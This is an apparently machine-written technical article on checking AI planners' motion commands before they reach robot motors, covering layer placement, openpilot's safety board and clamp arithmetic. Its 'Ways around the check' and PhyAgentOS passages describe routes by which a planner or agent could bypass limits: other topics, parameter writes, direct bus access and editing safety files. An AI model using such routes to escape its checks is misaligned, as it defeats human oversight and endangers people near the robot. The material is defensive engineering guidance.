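# Enforcing Actuator Limits Between AI Planners and Robot Hardware

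## From a planner's output to a motor

Actuator limit enforcement means checking a robot's motion commands in a component separate from the software that produced them. An actuator is the part that moves a joint, usually an electric motor with a gearbox. The checking component, or enforcement layer, compares each command with set limits on position, speed, acceleration or force, and then allows, blocks, alters or replaces the command. The layer may be a few lines in the robot's control program or a separate piece of safety hardware. A safety-rated stop, one designed and assessed to a functional-safety standard, often backs it up.

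The planner above this layer may be ordinary code, which computes a path by rules that an engineer can read, or a neural network, as in many newer robots. The network may be a large language model or a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into motion commands. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that safety training inside the model cannot replace a separate check. A well-trained model can still fail in an unfamiliar scene, and without a separate check, nothing stops its unsafe commands from reaching the motors. Real-world data also rarely contain the catastrophic failures that such training would need to cover.

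### The path of one command

"Put the plate on the stove" is a standard task for an arm in a simulated kitchen. A language model may receive this instruction first. It outputs text that includes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a named function, such as one that moves the gripper to a point. Some systems keep the language model further from the hardware. *PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the model is not allowed to issue raw hardware commands. The model instead writes a structured description of the task, and separate software checks that description and carries it out.

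Language models are slow by the standards of motor control. In *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a series of tests at the AI company Anthropic, most text-only turns without extended reasoning took about 2 to 8 seconds. With a high reasoning setting, two of the company's models typically took 15 to 60 seconds.

The tool call may start a VLA, which works in smaller and faster steps. In *Same Path, Less Time* (2026), one VLA action is seven numbers. Six are small relative movements of the robot's hand, scaled between −1 and 1, and the seventh controls the gripper. A new action takes effect every 50 milliseconds, or 20 times a second (20 hertz, Hz). Zhang and Deng (2026) estimate in *Neuro Inspired Robotics* that one run of a VLA takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, so computing each action afresh is usually too slow. The model instead produces an action chunk, a short sequence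 of future commands covering perhaps half a second to two seconds.

In *vla.cpp* (2026), a commercial UR10e arm executed 25 actions at 20 Hz and then waited for the next chunk of actions. The wait ranged from 0.11 to 3.65 seconds depending on the computing set-up, so the arm averaged from 17.7 down to 5 actions per second.

Motors need commands far more often than a planner produces actions. Industrial robot controllers require inputs at 500 Hz or above with hard deadlines, according to *Threading Optimization for Vision-Language-Action Model Inference in Low-Cost Smart Agricultural Manipulation* (2026). Intermediate software therefore converts the hand movement into joint angles and divides each action into smaller steps, called setpoints. A setpoint is the position, velocity or effort that a controller should reach in the current cycle. If the planner sends 20 actions a second and the software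 sends out 1,000 commands a second, each action becomes 50 setpoints.

The bridge can differ within one machine. On the walking robot in *From Tabletop to Walking Bot* (2026), the arm took a whole chunk as a single trajectory. The legged base accepted only momentary commands, so a background program sent them at 50 Hz and set the velocity to zero between the model's outputs.

Each setpoint then enters the servo stack, a chain of feedback loops in which each loop's output is the next loop's setpoint. ODrive Robotics' *Controller*, the manual page for a motor drive, describes the calculation. The position loop subtracts the measured position from the setpoint and multiplies the difference by a gain to get a velocity. The velocity loop does the same with velocity and adds a running sum of past errors to get a torque, which a motor-specific constant converts into a current. The current loop then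 sets the voltage.

The drives on the two-armed robot in *AthenaZero* (Morgan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) receive commands at 1 kHz (1,000 times a second). The robot's position and velocity loops run at 4 kHz and its current loop at 16 kHz. The construction robot in *Tripody* (2026) runs its velocity loop at 5 kHz and its current loop at 15 kHz. A 1 kHz joint controller completes 8,000 cycles during one eight-second turn of a language model.

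### The quantities that limits apply to

For a single rotating joint, position is an angle in radians (rad), and a full turn is about 6.28 rad. Velocity is the rate at which position changes, in rad/s. Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, in rad/s², and jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in rad/s³. Effort is the torque that the motor applies, in newton-metres (N·m), or a force in newtons if the joint slides. Effort can't be calculated from the other four alone, because it also depends on the arm's load and on what the arm is touching. The same torque swings a loaded arm more slowly than an empty one, and it doesn't move an arm that is pushing against a wall.

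Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* gives real values for a common research arm, the Franka Research 3. Its first joint may turn 2.90 rad either way from centre, at up to 2.62 rad/s, 10 rad/s² and 5,000 rad/s³, with at most 87 N·m of torque. A planner that sends only positions still has to respect all of these limits, because the controller works out the rest from successive commands 1 millisecond apart, as Franka Robotics explains in its programming guide:

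- velocity = (new position − previous position) / 0.001 s
- acceleration = (new velocity − previous velocity) / 0.001 s
- jerk = (new acceleration − previous acceleration) / 0.001 s

Suppose the joint is at rest and the next setpoint is 0.05 rad away, just under three degrees. The position is within its limit, but the step implies a velocity of 50 rad/s, about 19 times the limit. The implied acceleration is 50,000 rad/s², 5,000 times the limit, and the implied jerk is 10,000 times the limit. From rest, the jerk limit allows a first step of only about five millionths of a radian. Most of the violations a limit checker catches on such an arm are therefore likely to come from consecutive setpoints that are too far apart, even when each position is acceptable on its own.

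The control mode determines which of these quantities the planner sets directly. Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview* lists five modes, grouped here into four rows.

| Control mode | What the planner sends | What it leaves implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Joint position | An angle for each joint | Velocity, acceleration and jerk, which follow from the spacing of setpoints; effort, which the servo computes |
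| Joint velocity | A speed for each joint | The final position, which depends on how long the command stays in force; effort |
| Joint torque | An effort for each joint | All of the motion, which depends on load and contact |
| Hand pose or hand velocity | A place or speed in space | The angle and speed of every joint; effort |

ros2_control, the control framework for the Robot Operating System, divides the modes slightly differently, with command types for position, velocity, acceleration and effort.

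Zhang and Deng report that nearly all VLAs and policies trained by imitation command a position. A servo following a position command responds the same way to intended contact and to an obstacle, pushing harder as the position error grows until something gives way or a limit trips. In torque mode, a command well within the torque range can still accelerate an unloaded joint to a dangerous speed, which can be detected only by measuring the joint. For this reason, ODrive Robotics enables a velocity limiter by default in its drive's torque mode, though the user can turn it off.

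### How a software error becomes a movement

The same drive measures position in turns, whereas most robotics software uses radians. Suppose a planner needs a directly driven joint to rotate a quarter turn from zero, which is 1.571 radians. If the programmer has forgotten to convert the units, the drive receives 1.571 and treats it as turns, or about 565 degrees.

The position loop now computes an error of 1.571 turns instead of 0.25. With a gain of 20 per second, it commands 31.4 turns per second instead of 5. The velocity loop responds with a large current, and the joint speeds past the intended angle. Unless something stops it, the servo brings it to rest more than a full turn too far. If a mechanical stop or a person's arm blocks the joint, the error persists, the running sum in the velocity loop grows, and the current climbs towards whatever limit the drive has.

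No program crashed, and the number was small and well formed. A position limit of one turn would have caught the error, but a limit of two turns would have let it through. If the programmer had sent degrees, the command would have been 90 turns, which almost any range check would stop.

### What else can arrive from upstream

Wrong units are one entry in a fairly stable list of faults that an enforcement layer has to meet.

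- A value is out of range, such as an angle that the joint cannot reach.
- A value jumps. Zhang and Deng point to the seams between action chunks, since nothing forces a new chunk to agree with the one still running. Lost network packets can look the same: Franka Robotics warns that they may trigger discontinuity errors even when the original commands were smooth.
- A value is not a number at all. Dividing zero by zero yields a special marker, NaN, which can travel through later calculations like any other value.
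- The message has the wrong dimensions, for instance six values for a seven-jointed arm.
- A message arrives late, or the same message repeats.
- The command suits a different control mode. The figure 0.5 could be an angle, a speed or a torque.
- The planner crashes and falls silent, or a helper program like the 50 Hz one on the walking robot goes on sending commands after the planner has stopped.
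- Someone has taken control of the planner. Kim and colleagues describe attacks through written prompts and through what the robot's cameras see. The resulting commands may be flawless in form.

A new command can also be based on old data, and the command's time stamp will not reveal this. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the average age of the camera image behind an action as (H − 1)/2 + L steps, where H is the number of actions executed per chunk and L is the model's computing time in steps. With five actions per chunk, 50-millisecond steps and a 100-millisecond delay, the average age is four steps, or 200 milliseconds. An object moving at 0.1 metres per second travels two centimetres in that time. In simulations with targets moving at this speed, the 100-millisecond delay cut success from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% on another. Part of the loss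 came from the robot pausing while the model computed. In such a run, the gripper could close in the wrong place even if every command satisfied every joint limit.

### The level at which a model acts

The checks needed depend on where in this path the planner's control ends. The Anthropic tests are useful here because Berman and colleagues gave the same language models several kinds of control, mostly over simulated robots.

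At the lowest level, the models set motor commands directly on a four-legged robot with 12 joints and a humanoid with 29, and did badly. Real-time control needed roughly 83 commands a second, but the models managed 0.2 to 0.4, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model computed. Even then, no model got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position. A planner with this kind of access needs a check on every joint's torque and measured motion together in every cycle, because nothing else lies between the model and the drive.

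The models did better when they wrote a Python program to control the joints, and several kept the four-legged robot balanced for nearly two seconds. The program runs at the full speed of the control loop, so the language model's slowness gives no protection. A mistake in the program recurs in every cycle until something stops it.

One level up, the models steered a walking policy that other researchers had already trained. They sent it three speeds (forward, sideways and turning), and the policy worked out the joint movements. A check on the model's output can therefore cap only those three numbers, and the joint limits have to apply to the walking policy. On a physical robot, Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly judged from its camera view that a small trash can directly ahead was out of the way. The robot walked into the can, caught a leg on it and dragged it for a couple of metres before the staff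 intervened. A cap on walking speed would not have prevented the collision. One simulated task instead introduced a fault after the planner, silently corrupting the speed commands to test whether the model would detect the drift.

For the robot arm, the models supervised a VLA and could accept, edit or replace each seven-number action. Their success rate was far above the 0 to 5.5% they achieved when moving the arm themselves, but on the standard tasks every model did worse than the VLA alone. Claude Mythos Preview in particular overrode good actions too often. A supervising language model is another planner that can spoil good commands as well as repair bad ones, so the limit check has to come after it.

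The division of work between these levels is also changing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can specify exact gripper positions without a specialised robotics model underneath, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, although it pauses for seconds between movements. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes an experiment in which the group Robocurve gave Astra tools to adjust movement speeds and to send several commands without waiting for another model response. The median time for standing three bottles upright fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and successes rose from five in ten to ten in ten. However, the robot also moves more between one model decision and the next.

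Berman and colleagues conclude that physical access for such models needs clearer limits. Once a limit is set, designers still have to decide what command to send to the motor when the planner's command exceeds it. They also need a way to verify that the layer enforcing the limit works, given that it matters most when the software above it is failing in a way its makers did not foresee.

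## Where an enforcement layer can sit

Engineers can apply the same joint limit at five points between a model and a motor. A check near the model has access to the instruction and the plan, but little information about how the arm is moving. Closer to the motor, the check has precise measurements but not the plan, and the planner has fewer ways to bypass it.

| Position | Failures it survives | Delay it adds | Who can change its limits |
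|---|---|---|---|
| Check on tool calls | A bad request from the model | Little, next to the seconds the model takes | Anyone who can edit the agent's software, sometimes including the agent |
| ROS 2 node | A crash of the planner | Usually a few milliseconds at most, but with no guaranteed maximum on an ordinary computer | By default, any program on the robot's ROS network |
| Hardware-abstraction layer | A faulty message from any node | Microseconds within the control cycle | Whoever can edit the robot's configuration |
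| Separate microcontroller | A crash or freeze of the main computer | About 0.25 ms per message on a typical bus | Whoever can load new firmware |
| Drive firmware | The loss of everything upstream, including the cable | None beyond the drive's own loop, about 0.06 to 0.25 ms | Whoever can send the drive configuration commands |

### From the tool call down to the drive

A check on tool calls runs before the robot moves and often receives the rest of the plan with the call, so it can refuse a command because of what the command means. Kim and colleagues give the example of handing someone a knife, which a filter on physical quantities can't distinguish from handing over a spoon. ROSClaw, a layer between language models and ROS 2 robots, validates actions before they run.

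The weakness of this position is that the check receives little detail about the motion. One call can produce thousands of setpoints, and downstream software computes the path between the start and the end. The elbow may pass through a shelf even when both endpoints are acceptable. If the call starts a VLA, the check receives none of the actions that follow.

ROS 2 (Robot Operating System 2) divides a robot's software into programs called nodes, which exchange messages on named channels called topics. An enforcement node reads the planner's topic, checks each message and publishes the permitted commands on another topic for the controller. Autoware.Auto, open-source driving software built on ROS 2, has a similar layer in its vehicle interface. The code defines limits with thresholds, uses a clamp function and reports a timeout when the vehicle does not make a commanded state change.

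Such a node can use any other data on the network, including camera data showing where people are standing. It keeps running if the planner crashes, because the two are separate processes. They usually share a computer, however, so a frozen operating system stops both. Some developers instead wrap the check around the controller's own code. The wrapper receives the controller's final output without an extra message, but a crash in either part stops both.

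The hardware-abstraction layer converts general joint commands into the messages a particular drive expects. In ros2_control, each cycle reads the joints' measured state, runs the controllers and writes their outputs to the hardware. A limit in the write step applies to every controller, including any that an engineer forgot to wrap in a limiter. It can also compare each command with the joint's measured position in the same cycle, which would catch most of the jumps between setpoints described earlier. But controllers normally run in the same process as this layer, so an invalid memory access in one of them can crash the limiter too.

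An interposer is a separate microcontroller, a small computer with its own processor and memory, placed on the line between the main computer and the motors. It can use only the messages passing through it and any sensor readings on the same line, so it can't tell whether the gripper is closing on a cup or a hand. It also has to receive a whole message before passing it on, which adds a delay. Many cars and robots use a controller area network (CAN) bus, a two-wire line that several devices share. At 500,000 bits per second, a CAN message with eight bytes of data takes about a quarter of a millisecond, or a quarter of a cycle for a 1 kHz joint controller.

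The drive's firmware has the best measurements, since it reads the motor current and shaft position thousands of times a second. Some drives also have certified stop functions. But a drive normally handles one joint and has no information about the others. In an arm with two 0.4-metre links stretched out straight and a limit of 1 rad/s on each joint, the shoulder alone can move the hand at 0.8 metres per second. If both joints turn the same way at their limits, the hand moves at 1.2 metres per second, but neither drive detects a violation.

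Firmware limits also depend on the data the drive receives. Electric power steering allows far more torque at parking speeds than on a motorway, so a device that reports a false speed of 5 mph can get parking torque at motorway speed. The company comma.ai tried this in a Prius on a closed airstrip, and one of its engineers thought the car was going to flip.

### openpilot and its safety board

comma.ai makes openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that replaces a car's built-in lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. A neural network processes the camera images, and openpilot's other code turns the result into steering, accelerator and brake commands. The driver must watch the road throughout. Engineers call this a Level 2 system.

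All of these commands pass through the panda, a board with its own microcontroller that connects openpilot's computer to the car's CAN buses. comma.ai keeps the board's safety code in *opendbc*, its public repository for car interfaces. The board starts in a silent mode and transmits nothing until openpilot selects a safety mode, usually one written for that brand of car. One mode lets every message through, but comma.ai disables it in release firmware, so anyone who wants it has to compile and install their own version.

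A variable called "controls allowed" determines whether control messages may pass. comma.ai's older description, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, explains that the driver sets it by turning on cruise control and clears it by cancelling. Pressing the brake must always clear it immediately. The board does this itself, so a driver who brakes regains control even if openpilot's computer keeps sending steering commands. In the older description, pressing the accelerator also cancelled control unless the user had set a flag. comma.ai's current *Safety* page lists only the brake pedal and the cancel button.

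Not all messages need this permission. *Source code for panda.tests.safety.hyundai_common*, a comma.ai test for Hyundai cars, clears the variable and confirms that the board refuses imitation presses of the "resume" and "set" buttons. The board allows "cancel" whenever cruise control is on, which makes sense because that message can only return control to the driver.

While controls are allowed, other rules limit how strong a command may be and how quickly it may change. comma.ai bases these rules on ISO 11270 and ISO 15622, the international standards for lane keeping and adaptive cruise control. For steering, it expresses the standard as the time a car should take to move one metre sideways at maximum actuation, which is 0.9 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 27 metres in that time. If the sideways acceleration is constant, it is 2 × 1 m / (0.9 s)², or about 2.5 m/s²,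 a quarter of gravity.

The limits differ by car because steering units differ in strength and command scale. In an earlier version of openpilot's own code for Toyota cars, for example, steering torque could reach 1,500 on the steering unit's scale. With one type of tuning, it could rise by 15 per command and fall by 25. At 100 commands a second, the torque took at least 1 second to build from zero to its maximum and at least 0.6 seconds to fade back to zero. The code also set a maximum gap of 350 between the commanded torque and the torque the motor reported.

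The panda blocks a command that breaks a rule rather than correcting it. The *opendbc* documentation describes it as a board that "allows or blocks" messages, and the Hyundai test likewise checks that the command is simply refused. The board's software library labels rejected messages when they come back, so upstream code can detect that they were blocked.

The part of openpilot written for each car clamps commands before sending them. The earlier Toyota code capped acceleration at 1.5 m/s², below the permitted 2.0. The system therefore has two sets of limits, one that keeps ordinary commands acceptable and one that still applies if the first fails. In normal driving the board should have almost nothing to block, and a blocked command probably indicates a bug.

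comma.ai holds this code to a higher standard than the rest. Unit tests cover each supported car variant and must run every line of the safety code. Automated tools check the code against MISRA C:2012, a set of rules for writing C in critical systems, and a further test plants violations to confirm that those tools detect them. Before each release, the company also runs tests in simulation, on hardware and in vehicles. Full line coverage is worth having, but a test can run every line and still confirm a limit that is wrong for the car.

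### Why the network can be wrong

comma.ai concludes that none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network, or on anything else that runs on the main computer. The board guarantees that the driver can take over and that the car can't swerve too quickly, whatever the network produces. In a Level 2 system, doing nothing is also always safe, according to the company, because the driver is ready to act. Users may therefore change the models, the tuning or even the sensors, provided they leave the board's code and the driver monitoring alone.

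That proviso weakens the claim. comma.ai's safety model also requires the driver to pay attention at all times, and camera-based software on the main computer checks this. A limit that leaves a driver 0.9 seconds to react does little to protect one who is asleep. The claim holds for taking over and for sudden swerves, but the whole system's safety still depends on software outside the board.

It also transfers poorly to many robots. In openpilot, the driver is a backup controller who is already in position. An arm holding a heavy part over someone's bench has no such backup, and neither does a humanoid in the middle of a step. If the enforcement layer only blocks bad commands, the arm may drop the part or the humanoid may fall.

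### Ways around the check

A limit works only if the planner cannot bypass it through another channel to the motor. On a ROS 2 robot, several such channels can remain open even when the enforcement node is well written.

- **Another topic.** The controller reads checked commands from a topic, and by default any node can publish to that topic directly.
- **A service.** ROS 2 services are request-and-reply calls. One of them may switch to a different controller that takes its commands from somewhere else.
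- **A parameter write.** Developers often store limits as ROS parameters. Other nodes can change these while the robot runs, unless the developer has made them read-only.
- **A direct bus connection.** A program with access to the CAN adapter can address the drives without using ROS at all. Ordinary CAN messages carry no proof of their sender, so a drive will accept a well-formed command from any device on the line.

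Commands can bypass the checked route even without an attacker. A coding agent that receives an error on that route may try another, and a developer's forgotten test script may also use a different route.

To close these routes, the layer must first be the only path to the motor. Attaching it to a shared bus isn't enough, because other devices on the bus can still reach the drive. The bus has to be cut and the layer placed at the break, which is why comma.ai's wiring harness splits one of the car's buses.

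The layer also needs its own memory and power supply. If it shares memory with the planner, a fault in the planner can overwrite a limit. If they share a power supply, a voltage dip caused by a busy graphics processor can reset both the planner's computer and the layer. When the layer loses power, the motors should stop receiving the planner's commands.

Finally, the planner must not be able to write the settings. The panda only partly meets this requirement. Its limits are in firmware, but openpilot's code selects the safety mode and supplies some parameters, including a scale factor for Toyota steering. A mistake in that code could apply the wrong limits, although release firmware would still reject the mode that lets everything through.

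Owners can replace the firmware altogether, and in that case comma.ai relies on its rules for forks, which are modified copies of openpilot. A fork that changes the safety code must keep the full test suite and pass it, and can't use the openpilot trademark. Developers who ignore these rules face a ban from comma.ai's servers, as do their users.

### Independence from the model

Kim and colleagues centre their argument on such a boundary, which they call a modular safety guardrail. They require every plan and command to pass through it before reaching the hardware. The guardrail should share no parameters, training objectives or optimisation procedures with the model it checks, and as little training data as possible. It has a decision gate, which refuses plans that are unsafe in context, and an action gate, which constrains motor commands.

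The action gate is easy to make independent of the planner because comparing a speed with a limit doesn't require a neural network. The decision gate is harder to make independent because it may need its own large model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models from different makers can share training data and therefore fail on the same cases. A large model may also respond too late, so they propose that the action gate apply cautious limits until the decision gate finishes.

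The two gates can interfere with each other. In one of the paper's scenarios, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the arm while it is still holding the pan. Kim and colleagues propose that the upper layer turn the hazard into a region that the lower layer can enforce, with 1 metre of clearance instead of the 0.3 metres needed for an ordinary collision risk. The robot then slows down and sets the pan down further away.

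This scenario is hypothetical, and the wider argument also relies on reasoning about what each kind of safeguard can't cover, not on experiments. The case for an action gate that the model can't bypass is strong, and openpilot shows that a small company can build one. It is less certain that robots also need separate modules for context and human expectations, because the paper does not compare failure rates with and without them.

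### Limits outside the model's reach

Two systems from 2026 put the boundary in software. In one, PhyAgentOS, from Liu and colleagues, a supervising program in a separate process checks whether the model's task description, the robot and the safety configuration are compatible. If they aren't, it rejects the task before granting any access to the robot. Otherwise, it lists the operations allowed for that task.

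When a VLA drives the robot, components between the model and the robot's interface clamp and filter its actions. When the language model chooses each step itself, it can call only the listed operations, and the software checks their arguments. In both cases, safeguards at the robot make the final check on workspace, speed, timing and malformed commands. The limit values are in safety.yaml, a configuration file separate from the task files that the model edits. This separation protects the limits only if file permissions prevent the model from editing safety.yaml, because an agent that can write to one file in a folder can often write to the others.

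In *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent*, Talwar, Nijs and colleagues (2026) connected Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on one workstation, to a UR3e arm as its planner. The model could call nine basic operations as tools or write Python programs that used them. Both routes went through the same service, which controlled the connection to the arm. Many systems instead put their limits inside the tool functions, where a program written by the model can bypass them.

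If a request's target point lay outside a permitted box, the service moved the point inside. It also capped tool speed, joint speed and gripper force. Quick feedback loops, such as lowering the tool until it touched something, ran inside the service, so they did not have to wait for the model. The model worked in an isolated folder and could not modify the service.

The researchers gave the arm nine tasks with children's toys, five times each. The model finished 30 of the 45 trials without help. Over 1,034 motion commands, the arm's own controller triggered seven protective stops, and the operator pressed the emergency stop once.

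Several of these stops followed commands that had passed every check. The service tested only the point midway between the fingertips, so the box did not limit where the rest of the robot could go. In two trials the model turned the gripper by 90 degrees in mid-air. The point stayed inside the box, but the body of the gripper swung towards the arm in one trial and into the table in the other. In other trials the model lowered the gripper onto a toy with the fingers in the wrong position and pressed the toy into the table.

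The service is also only partly separate from the model. It starts with the motors locked, but the model can unlock them with one of its nine available operations. The lock therefore prevents movement at start-up but does little against a planner that persists or makes mistakes. The model and the service share a workstation, so a crash there stops both. If the arm's controller accepts network connections from other programs on the workstation, code written by the model could contact the arm directly unless something blocks that connection. The protective stops came from the arm's controller, which would have kept working in any of these cases.

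### Whether to put an interposer outside ROS

An interposer on its own board avoids most of these weaknesses. It applies the same limits to commands from a language model, a VLA or an old test script, regardless of how the ROS network is configured or which process has crashed. Its program can be short enough to test line by line, as comma.ai does, whereas nobody can test a full ROS 2 installation that way. Developers can also replace the planner every week without revisiting the safety code.

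However, the board has to decode the exact messages that each drive uses, and manufacturers often don't publish them. comma.ai maintains separate safety code and tests for different cars, and a robot builder would have to do similar work for each new drive. Some robots use EtherCAT, a faster network in which devices read and alter a message as it passes through them. A board that holds each message for inspection can disrupt the timing the drives depend on. On many commercial arms, the motor wiring is inside the machine, so the only accessible place for an interposer is the network cable to the arm's controller.

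An interposer can also be dangerous. Some people have built devices that alter the signal from a car's steering-torque sensor, which makes the power steering act as though the driver were turning the wheel. A fault in such a device can turn the wheel harder than the driver can resist. comma.ai believes the processor in such a device must be good enough for use in the steering unit itself, which requires the highest automotive safety rating, ASIL D. The panda doesn't have that rating, but it has less need of it because it sends only assistance commands that the steering unit already limits, and because blocking them returns control to the driver. A board that rewrites commands, or that protects a robot that is unsafe when commands stop, needs a much stronger safety case.

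The sensors on the bus also limit what an interposer can enforce. To cap the speed of a movement, it needs to measure that movement, and it may have only a sensor that the manufacturer never intended for safety. comma.ai's engineers raise this objection to enforcing limits on parking-mode torque from outside the steering unit, because the steering-angle sensor can glitch or fail in ways they can't fully test.

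The interposer is therefore most useful on custom robots, where the builder knows the drive protocol, can reach the bus and has a safe response to missing commands. On a commercial arm, the better place for the limits is usually the manufacturer's safety controller, behind a password that the planner doesn't have. The ROS layers can then handle checks that need information about the task.

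## How a command is clamped, step by step

Clamping a command means moving an out-of-range value to the nearest permitted one. For a moving joint, the permitted range changes every cycle because it depends on the joint's position, its speed and the distance it needs to stop. Most of the work is computing that range. The clamp itself is one line of code, much the same in a ROS node, on an interposer or in a drive.

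### One joint in one control cycle

The steps below are for a joint that takes position commands. From the previous cycle, the layer keeps the position it sent to the drive and the velocity that position implied.

1. **Check the message.** It must have the right data type, one value for each joint, and only finite numbers. A message that fails goes no further.
2. **Turn the position into a velocity.** Implied velocity = (commanded position − previous position) / cycle time.
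3. **Find the permitted velocities.** Three ranges apply, and the layer takes their overlap, from the highest lower bound to the lowest upper bound.
   - Velocity limit: from −maximum velocity to +maximum velocity.
   - Acceleration limit: previous velocity ± maximum acceleration × cycle time.
   - Braking distance: towards either position limit, at most √(2 × maximum deceleration × distance left).
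4. **Clamp** the implied velocity to that overlap.
5. **Turn it back into a position.** New position = previous position + clamped velocity × cycle time.
6. **Clamp the effort.** If the layer computes a torque itself, it caps the torque here. If the drive computes it, the layer can only set the drive's torque limit.
7. **Send the result and store it** for the next cycle.

A joint at speed v that slows at a constant rate a travels v²/(2a) before it stops. The braking bound, the highest speed from which the joint can still stop within the remaining distance d, is therefore √(2ad).

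The finite-number check comes first because a clamp may not stop NaN. In ROS's *joint_limits_interface.h* (2013), the limiter code from the first generation of ROS, the clamp takes the larger of the command and the lower bound, then the smaller of that result and the upper bound. Every comparison with NaN is false, so both C++ functions return their first argument, which here is the NaN. The NaN goes on to the hardware, and the position limiter also stores it as the previous command. The code uses NaN there to mark a limiter that hasn't started, so in the next cycle the limiter starts again from the measured position without any warning. If the command is infinite, the clamp turns it into the upper bound, and the joint moves as fast as the limits allow.

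*Hardware Safety Layers*, a guide from the robot-learning toolkit UniLabSim, prescribes a similar order. A schema check first rejects wrong types, wrong shapes and non-finite values. A range clamp comes next, followed by a rate limit that caps the change per step. A watchdog handles cases where no fresh command arrives.

The rate limit runs after the range clamp because the range clamp can create a jump. Suppose someone has pushed a joint by hand to 1.05 rad, past its position limit of 1.0 rad, and the joint may move at most 1 rad/s with a 10-millisecond cycle. If the rate limit runs first, it allows a change of 0.01 rad, but the range clamp then moves the command to 1.0 rad anyway, so the joint receives a step of 0.05 rad in one cycle, or 5 rad/s. If the rate limit runs last, the joint moves at 1 rad/s and returns to range in five cycles.

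The final step has to store the position that the layer sent. If it stored the planner's request instead and the planner repeated the same bad position, the calculated step would be zero. A layer that checks only the size of each step would then pass the position it had just blocked.

The cycle time also needs a check. The older ROS limiter multiplies the velocity limit by whatever period the control loop gives it, so after a half-second stall, a single command could move a joint with a 1 rad/s limit by half a radian. Some of the limiter's functions assert that the period is above zero, but release builds usually omit these assertions. A safer layer uses the nominal cycle time or caps the measured one.

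UniLabSim recommends testing the layer before connecting it to a motor. The tester injects a NaN to confirm that the layer rejects it, injects an out-of-range target to confirm that the clamp uses the configured limits, and cuts the policy's feed mid-run. The toolkit's code for the G1 humanoid exports the limits to a file and runs a simulated prototype. It doesn't include a production safety loop, so a developer has to write one.

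### A worked example

A joint has an upper position limit of 1.0 rad, a maximum velocity of 1.0 rad/s and a maximum acceleration of 2 rad/s², which also applies to braking. The cycle is 10 milliseconds. The joint is at 0.90 rad, moving towards the limit at 0.5 rad/s, and the planner commands 1.20 rad.

A position-only clamp replaces 1.20 rad with 1.0 rad. That is within the position limit, but moving 0.1 rad in 10 milliseconds requires 10 rad/s, ten times the velocity limit.

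Adding a velocity limit helps, but not enough. A class in the older ROS code does this for position-controlled joints, and it would output 0.91 rad. The implied velocity is now exactly 1 rad/s, but the joint was moving at 0.5 rad/s, so the implied acceleration is 50 rad/s², 25 times the limit. If the planner kept sending 1.20 rad, this clamp would also run the joint at full speed up to 1.0 rad and then command it to stop instantly.

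The full clamp starts from the implied velocity of (1.20 − 0.90) / 0.01 = 30 rad/s and compares it with all three ranges. The right-hand column shows the same joint moving at the same speed but starting at 0.98 rad.

| Range of permitted velocities (rad/s) | Joint at 0.90 rad | Joint at 0.98 rad |
|---|---|---|
| Velocity limit | −1.0 to 1.0 | −1.0 to 1.0 |
| Acceleration limit | 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.48 to 0.52 |
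| Braking distance to the upper limit | At most 0.632 | At most 0.283 |
| Overlap | 0.48 to 0.52 | None |

At 0.90 rad, the clamp reduces the velocity from 30 rad/s to 0.52 rad/s. The new position is 0.90 + 0.52 × 0.01 = 0.9052 rad, so the layer passes about 0.905 rad.

If the planner repeats its command, the joint speeds up for three cycles and reaches 0.56 rad/s at 0.916 rad. In the fourth cycle the braking bound becomes the active limit, at 0.579 rad/s, and in the fifth the joint has to start slowing down.

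In that fifth cycle the ranges do not overlap, and the gap between them is about 0.0004 rad/s. The braking formula assumes that speed falls continuously, but the layer can change it only once per cycle. If the acceleration limit takes priority from then on, the joint stops about 0.003 rad past its position limit. A simple fix is to use a lower deceleration in the braking formula than the joint can deliver.

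### When it is too late to stop

A joint at 0.98 rad moving at 0.5 rad/s needs 0.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.0625 rad to stop but has only 0.02 rad left. The acceleration limit requires a velocity of at least 0.48 rad/s in the next cycle, while the braking bound permits at most 0.283 rad/s, so no command, including one to stand still, satisfies both.

To stop in time, this joint had to start braking by 0.9375 rad. A layer that reacts only once a command or a joint crosses 1.0 rad acts too late at any realistic speed. The braking bound has to apply in every cycle, even when the joint is far from its limit and the bound doesn't change the command.

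A joint can still end up in this state if someone pushes the arm, an engineer tightens a limit while the robot is moving, or the layer starts up while the arm is already in motion. The code then needs a rule for which bound to relax.

The layer should usually relax the acceleration limit first, up to the hardest braking the motor can produce. Stopping within 0.02 rad takes 6.25 rad/s². If the engineer chose 2 rad/s² for smooth motion and the motor can manage 8, the layer can brake harder and keep the joint inside its range. If the motor can only manage 2 rad/s², a harsher setpoint won't shorten the stop, because the servo can't keep up with it, and the joint travels to about 1.04 rad. The position limit therefore needs to be far enough from the mechanical stop to allow for this overshoot. A robot that might spill a hot liquid or lose its balance under hard braking may need the opposite priority,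 with a wider clearance for the longer stop.

Programmers don't always make this choice deliberately. When its lower bound exceeds its upper bound, the older ROS clamp always returns the upper bound, because it checks that bound last. Which limit it violates therefore depends on which end of the range the joint has passed. For the joint that someone pushed to 1.05 rad, the velocity limit sets a lower bound of 1.04 and the position limit sets an upper bound of 1.0, so the clamp returns 1.0 and the joint jumps back at 5 rad/s. For a joint at −1.05 rad with a limit of −1.0, the position limit sets the lower bound and the velocity limit sets the upper bound, so the clamp returns −1.04 and the joint moves back at the permitted 1 rad/s.

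The newer framework, ros2_control, had a similar jump. According to the *Release Notes* for its 2026 version, Lyrical Luth, the limiter used to send a joint back to a soft limit in one update when the position command lay beyond that limit. It now moves the command back at no more than the maximum velocity, so the hard velocity limit takes priority over the soft position limit.

### Slowing a joint before its limit

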